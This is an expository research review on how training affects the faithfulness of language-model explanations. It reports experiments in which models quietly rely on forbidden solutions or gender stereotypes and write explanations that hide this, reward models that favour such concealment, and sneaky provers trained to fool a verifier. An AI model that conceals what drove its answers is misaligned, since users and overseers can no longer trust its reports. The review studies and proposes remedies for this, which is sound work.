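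One-word explanations are quick to read but leave out the reasons. For example, one pair of sentences describes a fisherman using a mobile phone on a boat and a fisherman sleeping on his boat. The explanation "sleeping" wouldn't tell the reader that the two activities exclude each other. For tweets, the words that trained models named most often included "not", "no" and "can't", which mean little without the words they negate. A redacted sentence is even harder to interpret, because the reader has to guess what is missing and why it mattered. The researchers didn't ask people to rate any of these explanations, and they left simulatability for later work.

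### Full sentences guided by influential words

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (also chapter 4 of Sun's thesis), used influential words to guide full-sentence explanations. Their method, G-TEx, first trains a small language model to answer questions and uses its attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others, to find the parts of the input that mattered. These can be single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. An extra layer then links the important words inside the model, and fine-tuning teaches it to produce the answer followed by an explanation similar to human-written ones.

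Three doctoral students in computer science rated 100 explanations from each version of the T5 model on a scale from 1 to 7 for coverage, lack of redundancy, lack of contradiction, and overall quality. The table includes the ratings for lack of redundancy and overall quality, where higher is better. Among questions where an inserted word changed the answer, "unfaithful" is the share with at least one explanation that didn't mention the inserted word.

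| Explanations guided by | e-SNLI: unfaithful | Not redundant | Overall | ECQA: unfaithful | Not redundant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary fine-tuning) | 47% | 5.86 | 6.28 | 49% | 4.41 | 5.53 |
| Single words | 36% | 5.80 | 6.06 | 45% | 4.27 | 5.20 |
| Pairs of words | 34% | 5.95 | 6.37 | 43% | 4.82 | 5.61 |
| Pairs of phrases | 38% | 5.92 | 6.26 | 49% | 4.67 | 5.63 |

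Explanations guided by pairs of words were the most faithful and the least redundant on both datasets. This is the best evidence in the study that faithfulness and plausibility can rise together. But although explanations guided by single words were also more faithful than the ordinary ones, the students rated them lower on both datasets. On ECQA, guidance by pairs of phrases hardly changed faithfulness but slightly raised the overall rating.

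Most of the differences in ratings are small, and the raters often disagreed. Their average agreement on overall quality was 0.29 for e-SNLI and 0.18 for ECQA, where 1 would be perfect. All four versions also learned from human-written explanations, which trained them for plausibility. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding faithfulness to training that already aims at plausibility, and doesn't show what training for faithfulness alone would do.

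The effect on accuracy depended on the model. T5's accuracy rose from 84.5 per cent to between 89 and 90 per cent on e-SNLI and stayed within 3 points of its original 61.6 per cent on ECQA. Sun describes accuracy as better than or comparable to that of the ordinary models, but the accuracy of a second model, BART, fell on ECQA from 56.9 to 41.8 per cent in its worst version. The students didn't rate BART's explanations.

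### Explanations of uncertainty

Chapter 5 of the thesis is about explaining why a model is unsure. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) gave models a claim and two pieces of evidence that might conflict. Their method, CLUE, involves no training. It finds pairs of phrases that strongly influenced the verdict, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and puts the top three into the prompt. A second version also reduces the model's attention to everything outside those phrases while it writes.

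Faithfulness was measured by inserting words and checking whether the explanations mentioned the ones that changed the model's uncertainty most. On DRUID, a set of real-world claims, the correlation for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was −0.080 with an ordinary prompt, 0.089 with CLUE and 0.102 with steering. On HealthVer, a set of health claims, the correlations were −0.028, 0.006 and 0.033.

Twelve native English speakers, recruited online, then each ranked the three explanations for ten claims. Together they covered 40 claims and 120 explanations from Qwen. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is best.

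| | Ordinary prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency with the input | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Lack of redundancy | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Both versions of CLUE did better than the ordinary prompt on every criterion, so in this study the more faithful explanations also seemed more helpful and less redundant. But the evidence is weak. With 120 rankings, random ordering would produce a gap of 0.13 or more between two averages about a third of the time, and the largest gap here is 0.22, for redundancy. Agreement among the raters was close to zero on most criteria.

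Sun and colleagues emphasize a different figure, which makes the preference for CLUE look stronger. Participants ranked a CLUE explanation first for overall quality 68 per cent of the time, and one from the ordinary prompt 33 per cent of the time. But the CLUE figure appears to combine both versions. Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so one of them would rank first about 67 per cent of the time by chance. CLUE did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness (73 per cent) and lack of redundancy (76 per cent).

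The researchers also report a mild tradeoff between the two versions of CLUE. Steering gave more faithful explanations, but people ranked them slightly lower for overall quality. The researchers suggest that steering keeps the explanation close to extracted phrases that may be fragmentary, while the unsteered model can add points that readers find important. This is sensible, but the gap is only 0.017, or two places across all 120 rankings. The thesis also describes the unsteered version as more helpful, although the rankings slightly favour the steered one.

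The thesis also describes an experiment in which Sun trained models towards one faithfulness measure at a time and then read samples of their chains of thought. Training on some measures made the reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, while training on others improved the scores but changed little that a reader would notice. Sun concludes that plausibility and faithfulness, as researchers now measure it, need not improve together.

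## How training on human preferences affects faithfulness

Reward models learn from people's judgements, and people can judge whether an explanation is plausible more easily than whether it is faithful. Preference optimization should therefore make explanations more faithful only if plausible explanations also tend to be faithful. In some experiments, it has made explanations less faithful, especially when a model has used information that people disapprove of.

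### Plausible explanations that mislead

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, 2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it wasn't.

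The study measured how common this was on two tasks, answering yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and picking which of two replies people had preferred. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation for each input. Language models then wrote related questions, and observers inferred from each explanation how the model that wrote it would answer them. People were the observers for the general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4 was the observer for the other task. On the general-knowledge questions, 77 to 84 per cent of the inferences were right, depending on the model and the type of explanation.

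People also rated the explanations for plausibility, judging whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. Among the four explanations of the same input, plausibility had a correlation of only 0.012 with the share of correct inferences, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters can't explain a correlation so close to zero.

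The result may partly reflect how similar the four explanations were. When Chen and colleagues made models defend an answer they hadn't chosen, the share of correct inferences fell from 83 to 38 per cent. Readers would probably find many of those defences implausible too, so a wider range of explanations might have shown a stronger relation. The experiment also didn't measure how well observers could predict the answers without an explanation, which Hong and Roth later measured.

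Chen and colleagues concluded, without training any models, that training on human approval may not make explanations better at predicting behaviour. They suggested rewarding prediction directly, as Hase and Potts later did.

### How a reward model can favour concealment

Training explanations to be plausible can make them less faithful. A reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it can't detect what drove the answer. An explanation that hides the real reason can therefore score higher than one that states it.

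Suppose a prompt includes an answer sheet and forbids the model to use it. The following example uses invented scores.

| What the model does | Chance of a correct answer | Score if correct | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem itself | 60% | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Uses the sheet and admits it | 80% | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Uses the sheet without mentioning it | 80% | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |

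A model that solves the problem itself and one that uses the sheet without disclosing it can write identical responses, which the reward model has to score equally. Undisclosed use gets a higher reward on average because it produces more correct answers. The reward model penalizes use of the sheet only when the model discloses it.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, checked whether a real reward model behaves this way. They put the solutions to 200 mathematics problems in the prompts. For each problem, a large Llama model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer that acknowledged using the solution, and a correct answer that didn't acknowledge it. They scored these with an openly available 27-billion-parameter reward model. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, correct answers that acknowledged using them scored lower than those that didn't, but higher than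 wrong answers. Without this instruction, both kinds of correct answer scored highly.

A reward model may also give higher scores to responses that conceal a cue's influence when the prompt forbids nothing. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, collected responses in which a cue had changed a model's answer, usually to a wrong one. In one example, a Stanford professor's opinion led a model to name the wrong ancient culture. In one response, the model wrote that a different culture seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another response presented the professor's answer as established fact. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of a reward model to score such responses. Excluding draws, it gave the higher score to the response that concealed the cue 63 to 71 per cent of the time.

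Chua and Evans give two possible reasons. The reward model isn't shown that the answer changed, so it may treat a true admission as an invented one. Users may also prefer a simple answer to one that shows hesitation. This could help explain why DeepSeek-R1, which learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, described the professor's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where it affected the answer, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. But the two models' training differed in other ways, and neither was trained with GPT-4o as its reward model.

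Ferreira and colleagues point to a related problem, which is that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to write reasoning that misleads the monitor.

### Math Book and BiasQA

Ferreira and colleagues built two tasks to test whether such scores change what a model writes. Each task involves information that the model must not use, which they call the protected feature. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes a chain of thought before each answer.

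In Math Book, the model has to solve one of three algebra problems in the prompt. The prompt also includes worked solutions to that problem and one of the others, with an instruction not to use them. In BiasQA, the model has to complete a sentence that mentions a profession, such as dental assistant, with a male or female pronoun. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions and gender.

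The researchers measured reliance on the protected feature by removing it. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with the word "person". An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gives the correct or stereotypical answer only when the protected feature is present, and the explanation doesn't mention that the model used it.

A larger Llama model judged whether explanations contained an acknowledgement. It agreed with hand labels 95 per cent of the time on Math Book but only 79 per cent on BiasQA, where it tended to flag acknowledgements that weren't there. The BiasQA figures may therefore undercount unfaithful explanations.

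In one Math Book problem, a patient takes five tablets, one every 15 minutes. He takes the first immediately, so he finishes after 60 minutes. Without the solution in its prompt, Llama multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75. With the solution, it answered 60 and listed the time of each tablet, as the solution did, but didn't say it had used the solution.

Llama was already using the solutions, usually without acknowledging them, before the researchers applied a reward model. Under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, the solutions raised its accuracy from 56.7 to 74.8 per cent, but only 1.6 per cent of its explanations acknowledged using them.

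### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Ferreira and colleagues first used the reward model only to select responses, without any training. In best-of-16 selection, Llama writes 16 responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table gives the results for the 27-billion-parameter reward model.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
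| Math Book: correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: use of the solution acknowledged | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: use of a stereotype acknowledged | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In the Math Book experiment, accuracy rose by 18 points with the solution available and by 22 points without it, so the benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15 points. Much of the improvement probably came from the reward model's ability to recognize correct answers. The fall in acknowledgements from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent could be chance, because these rates varied between runs by a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points. The experiment does show that the selected answers still benefited from the forbidden solution and almost never acknowledged it.

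BiasQA gives clearer evidence that selection increased hidden reliance. The profession's effect on the share of stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but acknowledgements rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also report that the share of unfaithful explanations rose steadily as the reward model chose from more responses. Their method exaggerates this rise because it compares the selected response with a random response to the prompt without the protected feature. If neither Math Book prompt had contained the solution, the selected response would have been correct 78.6 per cent of the time and the random one 56.4 per cent. At least 22 per cent of the explanations would have counted as unfaithful, even though there was no solution to use.

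### Training with DPO

In the second experiment, Llama wrote ten responses to each training question. Ferreira and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one for DPO and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They did this separately with the 27-billion-parameter reward model and a smaller 8-billion-parameter one. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations, both with greedy decoding and when the most common answer among 16 responses is used.

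| | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO with the smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO with the larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |

The larger reward model increased the unfaithful share in every column, most of all on BiasQA. Before this training, when a sentence mentioned only a "person", Llama chose "he" as the more traditional default. After training, it chose "she" for a dental assistant and explained that English increasingly uses "she" as the default pronoun. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but the one for "she" doesn't give the profession as a reason.

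The Math Book results after DPO are also easier to interpret than those from best-of-16 selection. With the larger reward model and greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 74.8 to 81.6 per cent when the solution was present, but only from 56.7 to 57.7 per cent without it. Training therefore mostly taught Llama to make better use of the solutions. Acknowledgements rose from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent, but the accuracy benefit from the solution grew by about twice as many percentage points.

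After training, for example, Llama's explanation of the tablet problem added up the times of all five tablets, got 150 minutes, and noted that this wasn't one of the options. It then took the final answer "from given data without summing" and stated that tablet 5 "will be taken in 60 min", which is the wording of the forbidden solution.

The smaller reward model is an exception. It didn't raise the unfaithful share on BiasQA, and with a majority of 16 the share fell from 14.1 to 9.8 per cent. The share also fell in a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with it, from 17.2 to 12.4 per cent. This is probably because training with this reward model hardly changed how much the profession affected answers, so there were few additional stereotyped answers to conceal. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the profession's effect rose from 4.8 to 7.9 points with greedy decoding and fell from about 10 to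 8 points with a majority of 16.

But the smaller reward model did make Llama acknowledge stereotypes less often. With greedy decoding, the acknowledgement rate on BiasQA fell from 26.3 to 15.1 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues note that reward models differ in what they penalize and how strongly, so the effect of preference optimization on faithfulness can depend on which one developers use.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

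Ferreira and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model some of the information it lacks. Before the reward model scores a response, they check whether the model's answer changes when they remove the protected feature. If it does, they add a sentence to the response, which in Math Book is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

When a response depends on the protected feature, the researchers add a sentence saying so, whether or not the model has already admitted it. The reward model then penalizes the response as it would a real admission, so the model no longer gains by hiding its use of the feature. Whether or not the model admits it, the response should score lower than an equally good one that didn't depend on the feature.

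One version adds the warning whenever the answer changes, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The other adds it only when the answer changes from wrong to correct, or from neutral to stereotypical, once the protected feature is present. The second version produces fewer false warnings, because a model's answer can also change at random.

In best-of-16 selection with the larger reward model, the second version of the remedy reduced Math Book accuracy from 93.6 to 87.5 per cent. The lost points had come from solutions that the user had forbidden the model to use. Without the solutions, the same procedure was right 78.6 per cent of the time, so they had added 15 points. The remedy removed 6.1 of those points, or 41 per cent. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the smaller reward model, it removed the whole gain. Accuracy fell from 89.2 to 71.4 per cent, compared with 71.7 per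 cent without the solutions.

On BiasQA, the share of stereotypical answers fell from 72.4 to 57.5 per cent, a 71 per cent reduction in the profession's effect. The first version removed only 9 per cent of the effect on Math Book and 32 per cent on BiasQA. Adding the warning to every response made little difference, so the improvement came from giving the reward model information about which responses depended on the protected feature.

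In these selection experiments, the remedy hardly changed how often responses acknowledged relying on the protected feature. It reduced unfaithfulness mainly by favouring responses that relied less on that feature, so there was less reliance to acknowledge.

The next table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations after DPO with the warnings.

| | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
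|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model, first version | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Smaller reward model, second version | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model, first version | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Larger reward model, second version | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

On BiasQA, both versions brought the unfaithful share below its level before DPO. Part of the improvement came from more frequent acknowledgements in the explanations. With the larger reward model and a majority of 16, the first version raised acknowledgements from 7.2 to 19 per cent.

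On Math Book, the second version lowered the share by only 1 to 4 points, and the first barely lowered it or raised it slightly. This may be explained by the reward model's scoring, which rated a correct answer that admitted using the solution higher than a wrong answer. On a hard problem, the only correct responses may be ones that relied on the solution, and DPO will then still train the model towards one of them.

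The small loss of accuracy again seems to come from relying less on the forbidden solution. With greedy decoding and the larger reward model, the second version reduced Math Book accuracy from 81.6 to 78.3 per cent when the solution was present. Without the solution, accuracy was 59.7 per cent, slightly higher than the 57.7 per cent after ordinary DPO, so Llama hadn't become worse at mathematics.

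The main limitation is that developers must know in advance which influences to forbid, and be able to remove them without changing anything else. This is easy for a solution in a labelled section of the prompt, but harder for a subtle hint about a person's background. The researchers also tested the models trained on Math Book with 300 programming questions that included the same kind of forbidden solutions. The second version reduced the benefit from the solutions in three of four comparisons, but only by about 2 points each.

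### Evidence that post-training can improve explanations

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the opposite effect. It compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models on 20 questions from US medical licensing exams.

They change or remove one concept in the question at a time, such as a symptom or the patient's age, and sample 25 answers to each version to measure how much the concept affects the answer. A language model then judges how important each concept seems from the explanation. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the measured effects and the judged importance, so 1 is perfectly faithful and 0 means no relation. The table gives 90 per cent confidence intervals.

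| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.019 (−0.269 to 0.312) | 0.286 (−0.010 to 0.585) |
| Llama 70B | 0.084 (−0.206 to 0.377) | 0.217 (−0.066 to 0.510) |

Both models scored higher after instruction tuning, but with only 20 questions, the intervals are wide. All four include zero and they overlap heavily, so the results only suggest an improvement.

McMillan and colleagues also warn that the higher scores may partly reflect better instruction-following. The pretrained models often changed their answers sharply after small edits and wrote long, confusing explanations, which made it harder for the language model to judge which concepts mattered. Siegel and colleagues found that differences between pretrained and instruction-tuned models were often due to the length of their explanations.

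These results are compatible with Ferreira and colleagues' findings because the two experiments compare different things. McMillan and colleagues attribute the gain to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but their comparison includes all the training that turned a pretrained model into an assistant. Ferreira and colleagues started with an assistant and added one more round of preference optimization. A model could become much better at explaining itself as it learns to follow instructions, then become somewhat less faithful when a reward model penalizes admissions.

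The incentives also differ. A doctor would expect an explanation to cite the patient's symptoms, so a model that relies on them has no reason to omit them. In Math Book and BiasQA, by contrast, the prompt explicitly forbids the influences. Comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned models on a dataset about social stereotypes would have been closer to BiasQA. McMillan and colleagues used such a dataset in other experiments but didn't make this comparison because of the cost.

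*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that studies of what affects faithfulness may reach contradictory conclusions because they use different models and evaluation methods.

### Following one model through its training

Comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training helps separate the effect of preference optimization from the effects of the other stages. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, did this with OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage. They tested the model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Each version answered each of 100 exam questions 20 times, with a cue in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer.

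The model followed the cue most often after supervised fine-tuning, but it was also most open about doing so at that stage. It often worked out the correct answer, noted that this conflicted with the cue, and wrote that it would follow the cue anyway. After DPO, it followed the cue less often, but when it did, it was more likely to conceal this, typically by arguing for the suggested answer as if it had reached that answer itself. After the final stage, it followed the cue even less often but was no more open about it than after DPO.

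Concealment rose slightly after DPO, but only as a share of the cases in which the model followed the cue, so total hidden influence may not have increased. For example, if the model followed the cue in 40 per cent of its answers before DPO and concealed this in 30 per cent of those cases, 12 per cent of all its answers would have had a hidden influence. If it followed the cue in 25 per cent of its answers after DPO and concealed this in half of those cases, the figure would be almost the same, at 12.5 per cent. Dhoot and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds for other model families.

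Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a much larger effect of DPO on a different kind of faithfulness: whether a summary reports the claims in its source. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed in only one claim, which agreed with what models believe in one document and conflicted with it in the other. They measured how much less often models summarized the conflicting version accurately.

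| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The changes also became harder for readers to notice. On conflicting claims about safety and social bias, the larger Tulu model reversed the source's meaning without warning in 6.2 per cent of summaries before DPO and 46.9 per cent after. The share of summaries that only weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges", rose from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent.

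Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data taught the models to avoid repeating harmful or false claims, even when the task was to report them. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still widened the gap by 11.5 points in a training run without safety data. Their results concern summaries, so they don't show that DPO reduces the faithfulness of self-explanations by as much. But the incentive is similar to the one in Math Book. A reward model that is given only a sensible-looking response may have no basis for penalizing an unacknowledged departure from the user's instructions.

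Mayne and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 at different stages, but measured how much its explanations helped observers predict its answers. They found that faithfulness may increase over post-training, apart from a drop at one supervised fine-tuning stage. This is compatible with Dhoot and colleagues' result because the questions about patients, employees and customers contained no planted cue. The model could become better at describing its usual criteria while becoming less open about cues.

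Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models misrepresent socially sensitive reasons in particular. If preference optimization had taught models to do this, changing a person's race or sex should produce more misleading explanations than changing other details. When models predicted people's incomes, changing race, sex or age made misleading explanations no more common. Changing education made them about 40 to 60 per cent more common, and changing occupation about 25 to 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and weren't trying to hide social bias. However, the test would also have given this result for race and sex if they rarely affected the models' predictions.

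## One reward for several goals, or a separate reward for each

Developers can train a model to give correct answers and faithful, plausible explanations by combining all three goals into a single score. Early experiments did this with small models. Some newer methods give each goal its own reward, and sometimes its own model.

### Weights and the Pareto frontier

The simplest combination is a weighted sum of losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce:

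$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_f L_{\text{faith}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The first term is high when the model answers wrongly, the second when its explanations are unfaithful, and the third when they are implausible. The weights *α*ᶠ and *α*ₚ determine how much the second and third terms count. Suppose training could produce any of four models, with the invented losses below. The last three columns give the total loss when *α*ₚ is 0.2 and *α*ᶠ is 0.2, 1 or 2.

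| Model | Task | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Total, *α*ᶠ = 0.2 | Total, *α*ᶠ = 1 | Total, *α*ᶠ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.28 |

Model D is worse than B on every goal, so no choice of weights would favour it. The other three form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which improving one goal makes another worse. Training selects the model with the lowest total, which is A when *α*ᶠ is 0.2, B when it is 1, and C when it is 2. Changing the weights changes which model on the frontier is selected but not the frontier itself, so developers would need better data or a better method to get a model that is better than B on every goal.

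Minimizing a weighted sum can also rule out reasonable compromises. A fifth model with losses of 0.34, 0.29 and 0.44 would be on the frontier, because none of the others beats it on every goal. But it is slightly worse on each goal than the average of B and C, so B or C has a lower weighted sum whatever the weights.

### UNIREX: training a model to rely on the words it highlights

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of loss to train models that explain an answer by highlighting words in the input. One part of the system answers the question, and another, the extractor, scores each word's importance. The plausibility loss trains the extractor to highlight the words that people marked.

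The faithfulness loss has two parts. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the answer falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. Faithful highlights have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the review "a cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". If the probability is 0.60 without the highlighted words and 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05.

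The faithfulness loss trains the answering model to rely on the words the extractor highlights. It can't directly train the extractor's choices, because selecting the top-scoring words is an all-or-nothing step. Much of the gain in faithfulness therefore comes from changing how the answering model decides, which could affect its accuracy.

The table compares training for plausibility alone with training for both goals. In each case, the model also learned the task, and the extractor was a separate network. Plausibility is a score out of 100 for how well the extractor ranks human-marked words above the rest. Task performance is accuracy for SST and CoS-E, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for the other three datasets.

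| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Plausibility | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.142 → 0.319 | 0.255 → 0.167 | 84.4 → 85.8 | 94.9 → 93.8 |
| Movies (whole reviews) | 0.024 → 0.283 | 0.238 → 0.216 | 94.3 → 93.7 | 95.8 → 94.3 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.180 → 0.293 | 0.390 → 0.321 | 76.1 → 76.4 | 64.1 → 62.5 |
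| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.127 → 0.135 | 0.322 → 0.165 | 71.8 → 71.9 | 69.9 → 67.5 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.311 → 0.335 | 0.371 → 0.346 | 87.9 → 87.0 | 90.8 → 90.5 |

Adding the faithfulness loss improved both faithfulness measures on all five datasets and changed plausibility by less than 1.5 points. Task performance fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Most of these drops are no larger than the variation expected between training runs, but performance dropped on every dataset.

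Chan and colleagues also found a tradeoff between faithfulness and plausibility when they changed the size of the extractor's output layers on SST. Faithfulness, measured as comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, fell from 0.189 for the smallest version to 0.179 for the middle one and 0.141 for the largest, while plausibility rose from 82.6 to 83.8 and then 84.5. The three versions look like points on a frontier, although the faithfulness scores varied a lot between runs.

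The researchers tried weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each explanation loss and kept the combination with the best average across the three goals. That average counts the goals equally, so a developer who cares most about accuracy might have chosen different weights. The published results include only the winning combinations, so they don't show the whole tradeoff frontier.

A user study exposed a weakness in the plausibility score: highlights can resemble a human explanation of the correct answer without supporting the model's own answer. Five people looked at the highlights in 50 review sentences and guessed the model's answer for each. They were right 84 per cent of the time for a UNIREX model trained on all the goals, but only 41 per cent of the time for a competing method whose highlights matched human ones about equally well. For example, the competing model had called "bad beyond belief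 and ridiculous beyond description" a positive review, while highlighting much the same words that people had marked as signs of a negative one.

### MARIO: four rewards for one explanation

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, trained a small language model to write an explanation in full sentences and then its answer. Their method, MARIO, starts with supervised fine-tuning on explanations that GPT-3 wrote for questions it had answered correctly. The model then writes its own explanations, which receive four scores:

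- Plausibility: a separate model's estimate of how likely the explanation is to be true as a statement of common sense.
- Diversity: the share of short word sequences that are not repeated.
- Consistency: how much the explanation raises the probability that an outside model gives the correct answer.
- Correctness: 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

MARIO keeps these scores separate. It sorts the explanations into bands for each score, labels them by band, and trains the model to write text that fits the labels. Researchers then ask for the top band on every score to get the best output. The table compares MARIO with plain fine-tuning and with a version that multiplied the scores into a single reward. It gives accuracy in per cent, followed by plausibility from 0 to 1. The MARIO results are from whichever of two versions did better overall on each dataset.

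| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | Single multiplied reward | MARIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 57.6 / 0.33 | 62.0 / 0.35 | 65.1 / 0.39 |
| QuaRel (everyday physics) | 77.0 / 0.71 | 79.5 / 0.72 | 79.9 / 0.77 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 63.7 / 0.53 | 61.7 / 0.52 | 66.1 / 0.55 |
| NumerSense (facts with numbers) | 46.2 / 0.60 | 50.8 / 0.60 | 55.3 / 0.63 |
| QASC (school science) | 58.6 / 0.44 | 57.9 / 0.43 | 60.2 / 0.47 |

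Accuracy and plausibility both rose on all five datasets, so a developer starting from the fine-tuned model didn't have to trade one for the other. That model probably had plenty of room to improve on both. Most of the plausibility gains were statistically significant, but the results table marks none of the accuracy gains as significant.

People also preferred MARIO's explanations to those of the fine-tuned model on 67 to 83 per cent of questions. On OpenBookQA, a model trained only on explanations that had led to correct answers scored almost the same as MARIO on accuracy and the automatic measure of plausibility. Yet people preferred MARIO's explanations on 70 per cent of questions and the other model's on 23 per cent. Training for correct answers left faults in the explanations that the automatic score did not reflect.

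None of the four rewards measures faithfulness. Ramnath and colleagues describe consistency as faithfulness towards the correct answer. Cheah and colleagues, who reward explanations for naming what changed the answer, object that consistency only measures whether an outside judge finds that the explanation supports the correct answer. They argue that rewarding consistency favours plausibility over an honest account of the decision and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases.

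A question from QuaRel illustrates the objection. Cutting bread with a bread knife gives a smooth cut and cutting cake gives a rough one, so the bread has less resistance. Suppose an explanation for "bread" raises the outside model's probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.9. Its consistency score is 0.4 even if the model that wrote it then answers "cake". The correctness reward would penalize the wrong answer, but a model that chose "bread" only because it was option A would receive both rewards in full.

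Adding rewards can also create new loopholes. Ramnath and colleagues tried rewarding factual accuracy, as judged by a larger language model. The small model began repeating itself, because that is an easy way to avoid errors. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. When they added the diversity reward to stop this, the model wrote incomplete explanations. For a question about Venus, it defined hypothermia but never mentioned Venus.

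### Prover-verifier games

Rewards based on a fixed judge are prone to this kind of exploitation. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the judge as well, to get solutions to school mathematics problems that were both correct and easy to check.

The game has two players, both models from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover's prompt assigns it either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky role, in which it should get the verifier to accept wrong ones.

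In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train a new prover against that verifier with reinforcement learning. Only the collected solutions carry over from one round to the next, so each verifier learns to catch the kinds of incorrect solutions that earlier verifiers accepted.

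The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution, *v*, is above the average for solutions to the same problem.

| Role and solution | Score above average | Score below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | *v* | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −*v* | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | *v* | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −*v* | −1 |

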